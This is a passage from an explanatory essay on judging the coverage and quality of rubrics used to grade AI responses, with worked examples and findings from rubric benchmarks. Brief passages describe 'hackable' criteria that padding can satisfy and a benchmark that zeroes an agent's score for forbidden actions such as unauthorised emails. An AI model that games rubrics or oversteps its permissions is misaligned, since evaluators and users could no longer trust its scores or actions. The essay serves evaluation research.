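Gopinath and Holmes later tried to resolve the conflict together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They and their colleagues argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program, and the suite grows as a result, so holding its size constant removes part of the effect of coverage. The correlation can also be low for statistical reasons when the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault. For one fault, only 23 of 6,068 available tests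 could detect it, but a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Because so few suites would miss the fault, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56.

They then tried a more realistic experiment with 231 real faults. They chose tests one at a time, keeping each only if it ran code that the earlier ones had not, and compared the resulting set with a random set of the same size. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault.

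So coverage seems more useful for choosing the next test than for certifying a finished suite. None of these experiments involved rubrics, but the grid probably works the same way. An empty cell is a good reason to write a criterion, but a full grid is much weaker evidence that the rubric is good, since an author can fill it with criteria like "Mentions pregnancy".

### Content validity

Exam designers say a test has content validity when its questions are relevant to the subject and represent all of it. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways an assessment can go wrong. In construct under-representation, it is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, and scores depend partly on something else, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. The ibuprofen rubric is too narrow,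 and adding a criterion for using bullet points would probably make it too broad as well.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the purpose. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, plain language in medical advice matters little if the rubric measures whether a model knows the facts, but a great deal if it measures whether a patient could act on the answer.

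Messick also argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test. For example, a high score on the ibuprofen rubric is reasonable evidence that a model gives good dosing advice to healthy adults, but the same score is poor evidence that the model gives safe advice about ibuprofen in general.

Designers often check content validity by asking a panel of experts. In a method that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, each panellist says whether an item is essential. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* gives the formula for the content validity ratio:

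ratio = (number who say "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If eight of ten doctors consider the criterion about the daily limit essential, its ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if everyone considers an item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. A small panel can produce a positive ratio by chance. If ten panellists decided by coin toss, at least eight would say "essential" 5.5% of the time, so 0.6 just misses the usual 5% threshold. Lawshe published a table of the minimum ratios needed to meet this threshold, which *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (2012) corrects and extends.

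The ratio has a more serious limitation for checking coverage. It separates necessary items from unnecessary ones but does not identify missing ones, as the teaching site Statistics By Jim points out. Every criterion in the ibuprofen rubric could have a ratio of 1 even though none mentions blood thinners. Similarly, the experts' approval of PRBench's criteria is good evidence that those criteria belong there, but little evidence of which others are missing.

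The course text *Unified validity and threats* recommends looking for omissions in an exam by comparing its questions with an outline of the subject. The grid is this kind of outline. A panel can also help find omissions if, before seeing the rubric, its members write down the rows and columns they would expect.

### Comparing a rubric with a reference

Researchers who study automatic rubric writing usually measure coverage against a reference rubric, which experts have written for the same task. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, use two standard measures:

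recall = reference criteria that the new rubric matches ÷ all reference criteria

precision = new criteria that match the reference ÷ all new criteria

Suppose experts wrote a reference rubric with 10 criteria, a new rubric has 12, and six criteria appear in both. Recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the new rubric includes, which is 6/10, or 0.6. Precision is the share of the new rubric's criteria that the experts also included, which is 6/12, or 0.5.

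Recall depends on what counts as a match between two criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a language model judge whether two criteria express the same requirement, whatever their wording. The same model had generated the criteria, and no person checked its decisions. *FinAutoRubric* also requires a match to contain the value that the expert expected, so a criterion with the wrong revenue figure does not count. *RubricRAG* (2026) gives partial credit. As *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) explains, a model rates the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9, and recall is the average of each reference criterion's best rating, divided by 9. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model compares the two rubrics as wholes, because one criterion may express a concern that the other rubric splits into several. Recall scores from different methods are therefore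 not comparable.

Most of these measures also treat every reference criterion as equally important. If the original ibuprofen rubric is the reference, a new rubric that lacks only the criterion about food has a recall of 4/5 (0.8), and so does one that lacks only the criterion about naproxen. If each criterion is counted by the size of its weight, the first rubric has a recall of 19/20 (0.95) and the second 14/20 (0.7).

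Writing more criteria is also an easy way to raise recall, so a recall figure means little without the rubric's length or precision. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' tests, candidate lists of 336 to 478 criteria matched 88% of the reference on average, but the 60 criteria that their system ranked highest matched only 35%.

The biggest problem is that the reference may be incomplete. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their expert rubrics record practitioners' judgement and are not a unique ground truth. Suppose 20 requirements matter in the example above, and the reference's 10 criteria each test a different one. The new rubric matches six of those criteria. If its other six criteria are useless, its true coverage is 6/20, or 30%. If each of them tests a different requirement that the experts forgot, its coverage is 12/20, or 60%, above the reference's 50%. Recall is 0.6 and precision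 is 0.5 in both cases. *RubricRAG* calls generated criteria without a good match "hallucinations", but some of them may be the most valuable in the rubric.

Researchers can instead compare the rubrics' scores rather than their wording, by grading the same responses with both and checking whether the scores agree. This avoids arguments about which criteria match, but the result depends on which responses they choose. If every response is addressed to a healthy adult, a rubric without a criterion about pregnancy may give the same scores as a rubric with one.

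### Estimating what two authors both missed

Even without a complete reference, two people can estimate how many requirements are missing by writing criteria for the same task separately and counting the requirements that appear on both lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of animal populations. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use the same calculation to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document separately.

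Take the two lists from the last example, with 12 and 10 requirements, but treat them as the work of two equal authors.

| | On author B's list | Not on author B's list |
|---|---|---|
| On author A's list | 6 | 6 |
| Not on author A's list | 4 | Unknown |

Author A found six of the 10 requirements on author B's list, or 60%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the requirements, A also found about 60% of the total. A found 12, so the total is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In general:

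estimated total = (A's requirements × B's requirements) ÷ shared requirements = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the authors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 requirements, so about four are missing. The calculation doesn't identify them, but it gives the authors a reason to keep looking.

With lists this short, the estimate depends heavily on which requirements the authors count as matching. If they decide that one of the six shared requirements is two different ones, the estimated total rises to 24, of which seven are missing. If they find a seventh match, the total falls to about 17, of which two are missing. Unnecessary criteria also inflate the estimate, because each author tends to include different ones, which lengthens the lists without adding to the overlap. A panel can use Lawshe's ratio to remove them first.

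The calculation assumes that author A is no more likely to find a requirement when author B has found it. But some requirements are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody. Suppose there are 10 obvious requirements, which each author has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each author finds nine obvious requirements and one obscure one. Both find 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 of the obvious ones and 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 of the obscure ones, or 8.2 in total. The estimated number of requirements is about 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2 = 12.2. Together the authors have found 11.8, so they appear almost finished, but they have missed 8.2 of the 20 requirements.

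The authors in this example never spoke to each other, but they find the same things easy and the same things hard. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, neither author could find certain requirements, perhaps because neither has ever treated a patient on blood thinners. Adding ten such requirements to the task would not change either list or the estimate.

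Karkehabadi and colleagues' results show the same effect in real rubrics. On two tasks, a single request to a model produced criteria that matched 82.9% of the expert reference on average, and their more elaborate system, built on the same model, matched 89.5%. Together the two matched 93.4%, so the overlap was 82.9 + 89.5 − 93.4 = 79.0%. From these averages, the formula estimates a total of 82.9 × 89.5 ÷ 79.0 = 93.9% of the reference. By that estimate only 0.5% remained to be found, but the actual figure was 6.6%. This is only two tasks, but the error is in the direction to expect when the same model writes both sets of criteria.

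The estimate can also be too high. If a pharmacist writes mostly about drug interactions and a paediatrician mostly about children, they will share few requirements even if they have found nearly everything. But rubric authors more often have similar training and read the same material, which tends to make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

The people writing the criteria must also work separately, or the overlap between their lists won't be informative. For ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues used a model to extract key insights from the source material, gave these to two researchers, and had one draft each rubric and the other review it. This is a sensible way to improve a rubric, but a reviewer who starts from a colleague's draft will agree with most of it. The second researcher could write a list before opening the draft, which would also provide an estimate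 of coverage.

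## Who should write the criteria, and what does each author miss?

Two authors with the same training tend to leave out the same requirements, so a second author helps most when they know something the first doesn't. Criteria can come from experts in the field, the person who set the task, a language model that reads the request or the documents it is based on, or people who read real responses and note what went wrong.

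### Experts and task authors

Whoever set a task knows things about it that nobody else can look up. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate published AI research, relied on this knowledge. The team contacted 42 authors of recent papers, and 20 agreed to help. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric and revised it after internal reviews. The paper's author then checked it, often over several rounds, and clarified anything the paper left ambiguous. Having outsiders write the first draft probably helped, because an author may not notice what a paper leaves unexplained.

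The engineers kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, with 69 in the shortest rubric and 1,963 in the longest. Each rubric took many tens of hours. Starace and colleagues say that other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid, because someone had to choose what was important. They also tried having models write the rubrics, but the models of early 2025 struggled to produce a reliable one from start to finish, even though they summarised papers very well. People also found the long drafts hard to review.

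A model's draft can still save time on smaller tasks. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, a model drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds, swapping rubrics for the second. This took about 150 hours in total.

Experts can also demand too much. According to *FinAutoRubric*, the expert rubrics in one financial benchmark list many facts that the query does not request. A response can lose points under such a rubric for omitting facts that only the expert had in mind.

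### A model that reads only the request

The cheapest author is a model given only the user's request. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a model's rubric predicts which of two responses people prefer. It used 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each labeled with the preferred response. About 37% of the pairs involve conversation, 24% programming, 24% science, and the rest instruction-following and safety.

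Only pairs of responses that are hard to judge were kept. In some, the request combines several requirements, which may be unstated (a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks). In others, the worse response looks better because it is more neatly formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long. Pairs were also kept if models made at least two reasoning errors when judging them.

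Nine annotators who knew the subjects wrote the human rubrics, most of which have four to six criteria. For each request, two people separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only criteria that had consensus. This procedure produces clean rubrics, but it may discard a good criterion that only one person thought of.

Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, and the human rubric. The figures are preference accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

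| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, some judges do worse than guessing, presumably because so many of the worse responses look better. Gemini-3-Flash gained 1.6 points with its own rubric and another 27.3 with the human rubric. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the criteria.

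Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, checking those from five rubric-generation methods against human ones. They counted a match only if the generated criterion checked the same thing as a human one and was not much broader. They used a model to decide the matches, and its decisions agreed with people's on 79% of a sample of 200.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Share of human criteria matched (recall) | Share of generated criteria without a match |
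|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people chose, had about twice the recall of TICK. But when both methods used DeepSeek-v3.2, CheckEval's preference accuracy was only 3.4 points higher (53.8% against 50.4%). About ten of CheckEval's 14.6 criteria match nothing in the human rubric, and this may partly explain the small gain, since there are enough of them to outweigh the rest. Some could be useful criteria that the annotators forgot, but the low accuracy suggests that most don't help with these pairs.

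Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Repeated rounds of revision didn't help either. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request, and 85.3% with up to eight. Extra samples from one model seem to mostly repeat its earlier criteria, as extra authors with the same training would.

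Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off near 85%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous preferences and partly to judges that misapply the criteria. One judge chose a response for its better explanation, even after noting that it lacked the complete code the rubric required. On a sample of 100 pairs, people using the human rubrics matched the labels 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, so roughly half of Gemini's shortfall was due to the judge. The ceiling also depends on the test, since human rubrics reached only 75.1% in *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), on 230 of the same pairs with that study's judge.

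### Do human rubrics just share the labellers' taste?

People both labelled the pairs and wrote the winning rubrics, so the human advantage may partly reflect shared taste. If an annotator and a labeller both dislike long answers, the annotator's criteria will match the labeller's choices whether or not the shorter answer is better. Writing the criteria before seeing the responses prevents an annotator from fitting them to a particular pair, but it doesn't remove shared preferences.

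*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write the criteria. The model was given about 36,600 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and asked which criteria would tell the better response from the worse. The method gathered its answers into a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learned weights that made the preferred response score higher as often as possible. For a new request, it picks six criteria from the bank without looking at the responses.

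This method reached 82.8% on RubricBench without any handwritten criteria. With the same judge, human rubrics reached 83.1% and the judge's own rubrics 59.0%. HelpSteer3 is also one of the datasets that supplied RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test, so the program could not have just memorised the pairs. But it could still learn what this group of labellers tends to like, and that seems to be enough to match the human rubrics. The 27-point gap is therefore not a clean measure of how much better people understand a request.

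Shared taste is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. The human criteria needed no weights fitted to thousands of preferences, so they must capture something about the individual requests. The two kinds of rubric also succeed on different pairs:

| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 69.6% |
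| Only the learned criteria right | 13.3% |
| Only the human rubric right | 13.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.7% |

If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 2.9% of pairs, which is close to the actual figure. Both rubrics should get clearly mislabelled pairs wrong, so those pairs can't account for many of the human rubrics' errors. Pairs where neither response was clearly preferred could still explain many of them.

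The disagreements also show what each author misses. One user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions because none of them checked whether the response did the task, whereas the human rubric required the revised text. Another user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet. The human rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a reply with unrequested paragraphs, while the learned criteria favoured the short one. Human rubrics did better on safety, at 92.5% compared with 83.8% for the learned criteria.

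In the 100-pair sample, people's choices matched the labels 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. This suggests that bad criteria can mislead people. A cleaner test would also include people who choose without a rubric, because without them we can't tell how much of the 92% came from the rubrics and how much from shared judgement.

Human-written rubrics don't always match other people's idea of a good answer. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, HealthBench's physician-written rubrics scored physician-written answers above answers meant to be bad only about 60% of the time. The latter came from a model told to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, and some may have been fairly good.

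### What a model's list leaves out

*RubricRAG* illustrates the kind of requirement a model misses when it generates criteria from the request alone. In the example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for this request in HealthBench. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, generated one rubric from the request alone and another with the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar requests added to its input.

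| Subject | Physicians | Model, request only | Model with similar rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Arrange transport with the staff and follow their guidance while waiting | Transfer to a hospital immediately | Call for emergency help and prepare for transport |
| Complications | Seven, including breech position and cord prolapse | Three examples, such as heavy bleeding | Four examples, such as heavy bleeding |
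| Care while waiting | Massage the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after birth | No home management without professional care | Monitor mother and baby, keep the mother hydrated |
| Impossible advice | Penalty for manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself | No treatment that needs equipment the post lacks | Penalty for advice that is impractical in a rural setting |

The model's first list is sensible but would suit almost any obstetric emergency, whereas the physicians thought about what this woman could physically do. But the physicians' list both rewards suggesting light pressure to help a prolonged labour along and penalises light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Both of the model's lists deduct points for avoiding something dangerous, the same sign error found in Gunjal and colleagues' samples.

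Across 300 HealthBench requests, showing the model expert-written rubrics for similar requests reduced the share of physicians' criteria that it missed from 56% to 41%. The model also repeated itself more, for example by rewarding a recommendation to transfer the patient and separately penalising its absence, and the share of near-duplicate pairs of criteria rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. Scores from the new rubrics followed the physicians' scores more closely, with the rank correlation rising from 0.43 to 0.55. The method still depends on experts, who must already have written rubrics for similar requests.

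The length of a model-written rubric can also be a poor guide to how many criteria a task needs. In *Rubricon*'s comparison of four benchmarks, expert rubrics average between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria, depending on the benchmark, while rubrics from one generation method average between 19.5 and 22.1. The experts may have had different instructions for each benchmark, but the method evidently does not adapt the number of criteria much to the task.

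Rubrics written by newer models still miss criteria that physicians include. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, researchers had Claude Opus 5 and two open models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. They then edited answers from GPT-5.6 Terra to meet every generated criterion, and checked whether the answers also met more of the physicians' criteria. Only Opus 5's rubrics produced a clear improvement, and it was small. The edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. When the researchers instead edited the answers to fail the generated rubrics, the answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had originally met.

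The models and the physicians therefore agree on the basics, which a good answer already includes, and disagree about what it still lacks. This doesn't prove the physicians right, because editing answers to satisfy the physicians' rubrics hardly improved their scores on the generated rubrics either. Each author may have found requirements that the other overlooked. But a developer who uses a generated rubric to improve an already good model shouldn't expect experts to notice much difference.

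### A model that reads the documents

Some criteria are impossible to write from the request alone. In one legal task that Karkehabadi and colleagues studied, the goal is to review a proposed contract and write a memo for a procurement committee. An expert criterion requires the memo to give the contract's total value, $43.2 million, which appears only in the documents.

Their system searches the documents in five ways:

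- It suggests criteria freely, in four separate runs.
- It goes through the contracts provision by provision.
- It follows each person, company or asset from one document to another.
- It takes each stated fact and considers whether the finished work should mention it.
- It returns to existing criteria and adds missing names, dates and amounts.

Following an item across documents can expose a contradiction. In an example from the paper, the text mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A good criterion requires the reviewer to point out the difference.

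Searches by provision, by item and by fact each raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points when they were added during development. Getting more output from the existing searches raised it by at most 1.5 points. This is consistent with the RubricBench result that extra samples help little, and it suggests that it is better to ask a model to look at the material differently than to ask it to try again.

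On the four tasks set aside for testing, the full pool of candidate criteria had a recall of 0.876, while the 60 highest-ranked criteria had a recall of 0.349. The ranker that chose those 60 had no access to the expert reference. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to the five most similar candidates, on the theory that an idea that keeps coming up is probably important.

For comparison, Karkehabadi and colleagues selected criteria with a greedy procedure that uses the reference. At each step, it picks the candidate that matches the most reference criteria that are still unmatched. Suppose the reference for the ibuprofen question has six criteria: the dose, the daily limit, health conditions, blood thinners, pregnancy, and headaches that need urgent care. A model has written six candidates, and the rubric has room for three.

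| Candidate | Reference criteria it matches |
|---|---|
| A. Gives a single dose and a daily limit | Dose, daily limit |
| B. States the daily limit | Daily limit |
| C. Warns against exceeding 1,200 mg a day | Daily limit |
| D. Names conditions and medicines that make ibuprofen risky | Health conditions, blood thinners |
| E. Advises against ibuprofen in later pregnancy | Pregnancy |
| F. Warns people who take blood thinners | Blood thinners |

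The greedy procedure starts with A, which matches two reference criteria. It adds D next because D matches two more, while B and C now add nothing. E is third and adds pregnancy. Recall is 5/6, or 0.83, the highest possible with this pool because no candidate covers urgent headaches. The ranker would probably choose A, B and C, since they are the most similar to one another. Those three match only the dose and the limit, so their recall is 2/6, or 0.33. The coverage-selection gap is the difference between the two recall values, 0.50.

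The real gap looks like this:

| Criteria kept | Recall of the ranker | Recall of greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

The paper concludes that selection, rather than generation, is now the bottleneck. However, the gap at 60 criteria is less surprising than it looks. On three of the four tasks, the pool matched only 51 or 52 reference criteria, and greedy selection never needs more than one pick for each, so it was bound to reach the maximum within 60 picks. A real author can't select this way, because greedy selection uses the reference, and anyone who already had the reference would not need to write a rubric. The more useful finding is that this ranker selects criteria poorly. It rewards repetition, but a short rubric needs criteria that differ from one another. A ranker that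 subtracted points for similarity to criteria already chosen might do much better.

Four tasks from one area of law are also a small sample, and both columns depend on the model's own matching, which was not checked.

Reading the documents doesn't supply every criterion. On one development task, which Karkehabadi and colleagues marked more strictly, 20% of the remaining missed criteria required outside knowledge and 15% concerned the finished work as a whole. An expert would be well placed to add both kinds.

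### Criteria that people find in responses

All of these authors can write criteria without seeing a response. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) argued that doing so is a mistake. They built EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria and the user edits them, then marks sample responses as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several automatic checks and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks.

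In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine people who built products with language models developed criteria for grading responses to a task, extracting well-known names from tweets. Seven began with criteria and two began by marking responses. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they marked, which the study calls criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any response that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more responses, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

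Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging responses. That is a strong claim to base on nine people and one task, but it is plausible because an author can't easily plan for a problem that has never come up, such as the one with hashtags. Both participants who marked responses before choosing criteria found it useful, and one who hadn't done so said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

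The argument for writing criteria before reading responses is that responses can lower an author's standards. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their original rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. In the second case, the rubric now describes what the model does rather than what it should do. Reading responses also won't show an author a requirement that all of them miss, such as the warning about urgent headaches. And if an author adjusts the criteria while comparing two models, the new wording may favour one of them.

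Later studies support both sides. The human rubrics in RubricBench did well although the annotators wrote them without seeing the responses, but Zhang and colleagues tested some of the finished rubrics on other responses before using them. Sun and colleagues' learned criteria depended heavily on comparing responses. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5% when the model had to describe what makes a good response instead of what separates two actual ones. But the comparisons also produced criteria that failed to check whether the response had done what the user wanted, which an author starting from the request would be unlikely to forget.

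The responses used to test a rubric don't have to come from the model under test. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), writing a rubric in a single pass brought only limited gains, and a model did better when it tested versions of the rubric on pairs of invented responses. The *PPT-Eval* annotators made two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, deliberately completing the tasks to different degrees, and checked whether the rubrics scored the attempts as expected. Although experts had already reviewed the rubrics twice, the annotators found problems in the rubrics and corrected them before testing any agents.

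An author can combine the two approaches by writing a first version from the request, saving a copy, and then revising it after reading responses from several models. Changes that add a requirement or clarify the wording are usually safe. A change that lets previously failing responses pass needs a better justification than that models often fail the criterion. After any change, the author has to regrade the earlier responses, because scores from two versions of a rubric aren't comparable.

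## Which faults can be found by reading a rubric?

An author can check a rubric before any model has answered the request. This takes little work, since the author needs only the rubric, the request and some idea of what usually goes wrong.

### A catalogue of faults

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present a list of common faults called RIFT, short for Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy. They built it from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. In the first of four rounds, three experts wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric. GPT-5.2 grouped these into candidate faults, and the experts revised the names and definitions it had written. In later rounds, the experts labelled new rubrics with the current list and noted any problems it missed. They stopped when more rubrics no longer led to new faults or substantial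 changes to the list.

The April 2026 version of the paper lists eight rubric faults. In the table, the low-signal example uses the ibuprofen question, and the other examples come from the paper.

| Fault | What is wrong | Task | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Words such as "clear" have no stated meaning | Summarise a study | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements share one verdict | Summarise an article | One criterion for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
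| Ungrounded | The judge must check a fact without the answer or a procedure | Add up 30 invoices | "Totals are correct" |
| Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | Write a haiku about winter | At least five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | Nothing tests a requirement that the request implies | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Only tone, grammar and spelling |
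| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | Give a recommendation | At least ten pros and ten cons |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | Write an essay | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Low signal | The rubric is too generic to separate good responses from bad | Say how much ibuprofen to take | "Mentions ibuprofen" |

Several of these are the wording problems fixed earlier in the ibuprofen example. The label "missing criteria" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, and applies only if the request implies something checkable and no criterion tests it at all. If the rubric tests the requirement vaguely, it is labeled subjective instead. A rubric that omits something the request doesn't imply may get no label.

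The list has eight faults partly because GPT-5.2 was told to produce seven to ten and to merge when in doubt. The list was also incomplete. The later version separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal", and adds "miscalibrated weighting", in which minor criteria can make up for failing the main task. In the paper's example, a memo about whether to freeze a project earns 5 points for the right filename and 1 point for the right recommendation.

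### Human and synthetic rubrics

In the April version, annotators found that 47.4% of human-written rubrics and 36.7% of synthetic ones were missing criteria. They labelled 63.2% of the human-written rubrics and 20.0% of the synthetic ones as misaligned or rigid.

These percentages fit a sample of 19 human and 30 synthetic rubrics, so the first difference could easily be chance. It would disappear if two fewer human rubrics had the fault. The second difference is too large to explain that way. Experts may demand too much, as they did in the financial benchmark mentioned earlier. But RIFT's human and synthetic rubrics came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may also explain it.

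The figures for missing criteria probably understate how much rubrics leave out. An annotator can tell from the request that an email needs a subject line, but may not know that a medical answer needs a warning about a rare drug interaction.

### Can software find the faults?

The April version also tested automatic detectors, scoring each with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged rubrics that really have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty rubrics that the detector flags):

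F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that never correctly flags a faulty rubric. A useless detector can still score well if the fault is common. If a share *p* of rubrics has the fault, a detector that flags every rubric has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

The paper's table of how common each fault is implies that about 20 of the 49 rubrics had missing criteria, so *p* is 0.41 and flagging every rubric would score 0.58. Detectors based on agreement and variance in scores did hardly any better, which is unsurprising because agreement between judges doesn't show what a rubric omits. A language model that read and classified the rubrics scored 0.686, so reading them did help. But it scored 0.000 on hackable rubrics because it didn't correctly identify any.

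All of these scores may be somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the detectors' thresholds on the same rubrics they used for testing.

The later version instead puts known faults into good rubrics. Aich and colleagues started with 60 expert rubrics, half for professional work such as reports and half for command-line tasks. For each of eight faults, they made a copy of every rubric with that fault in about half its criteria. They took 17 measurements of each original and each damaged copy. One was the average content validity ratio, with GPT-5.5 simulating a panel of five experts who vote on whether each criterion is essential.

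A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measurements to name the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the request and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. It correctly identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics and missed all 60 ungrounded ones. It also overused the label "misaligned", which was right only a third of the time.

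The comparison is unfair to Claude, though. The classifier was given the differences between each rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude was given only one version and also had to consider that it might be undamaged. Having the original helps most with finding missing criteria. Deleting half the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric on average, which is easy to notice next to the full list, but an author who has forgotten a criterion has no full list to check against. The remaining criteria looked fine individually, and the measure of how well the rubrics represented the task's objectives fell only slightly.

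Other faults were visible in the criteria. When a model rewrote criteria so that keywords, headings or length could satisfy them, the simulated experts' average rating fell sharply, and a panel of three other models confirmed this. Models can therefore detect some hackable criteria, but these were made hackable on purpose and may be cruder than the ones people write by accident.

Merging criteria made a rubric worse but raised its average relevance score, because a criterion that combines two requirements relates to more of the task. A developer who automatically improves rubrics using average relevance could therefore end up with fewer, more muddled criteria.

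### Checking the weights

Rubric authors can also check whether the weights match each criterion's importance. Aich and colleagues compared the size of each criterion's weight with the simulated experts' votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could calculate a correlation, it was negative, so the experts tended to rate heavier criteria as less essential. GPT-5.5 played the experts, so for some of these rubrics the votes may be wrong rather than the weights. The average correlation was only 0.195, and with about 15 criteria per rubric, individual correlations will vary a good deal around it, so some may be negative by chance.

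Another check is to calculate how much of the score a response can keep if it fails only one essential criterion. Suppose every criterion in the ibuprofen rubric is essential except the one about food. The lightest essential criterion has a weight of 4, and the absolute values of all the weights add up to 20, so a response that fails only that criterion keeps 16/20, or 80%.

Across the 60 expert rubrics, the average was 95%. In a long rubric, almost any single failure lowers the score only slightly, even if the author weighted everything sensibly. With 15 equally weighted criteria, for example, a response that fails one still keeps 93%. If one failure should be enough to fail a response, the author needs a rule that overrides the total. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents, uses such a rule for safety. If an agent takes a forbidden action, such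 as emailing someone the task didn't authorise, its whole score becomes zero.

### Going through the request

An author can look for missing criteria more systematically by listing what the request asks for and searching the rubric for each item. *Rubricon* has a model do this in three steps:

1. The model breaks the request into separate requirements and quotes the words that justify each one. It includes direct instructions, format, audience and tone, prohibitions, and any working the user wants to see.
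2. It marks each requirement as covered, partial or uncovered. To mark one as covered, it must cite a criterion that a response would fail by ignoring the requirement. A general criterion such as "the response is well-organized" doesn't count.
3. It writes a new criterion for each gap, skipping requirements that every plausible response would meet.

Suppose a user writes, "How much ibuprofen can I take for a headache? What are the daily limits for ibuprofen and paracetamol? I'm on warfarin. Please keep it under 100 words." An audit of the ibuprofen rubric might look like this:

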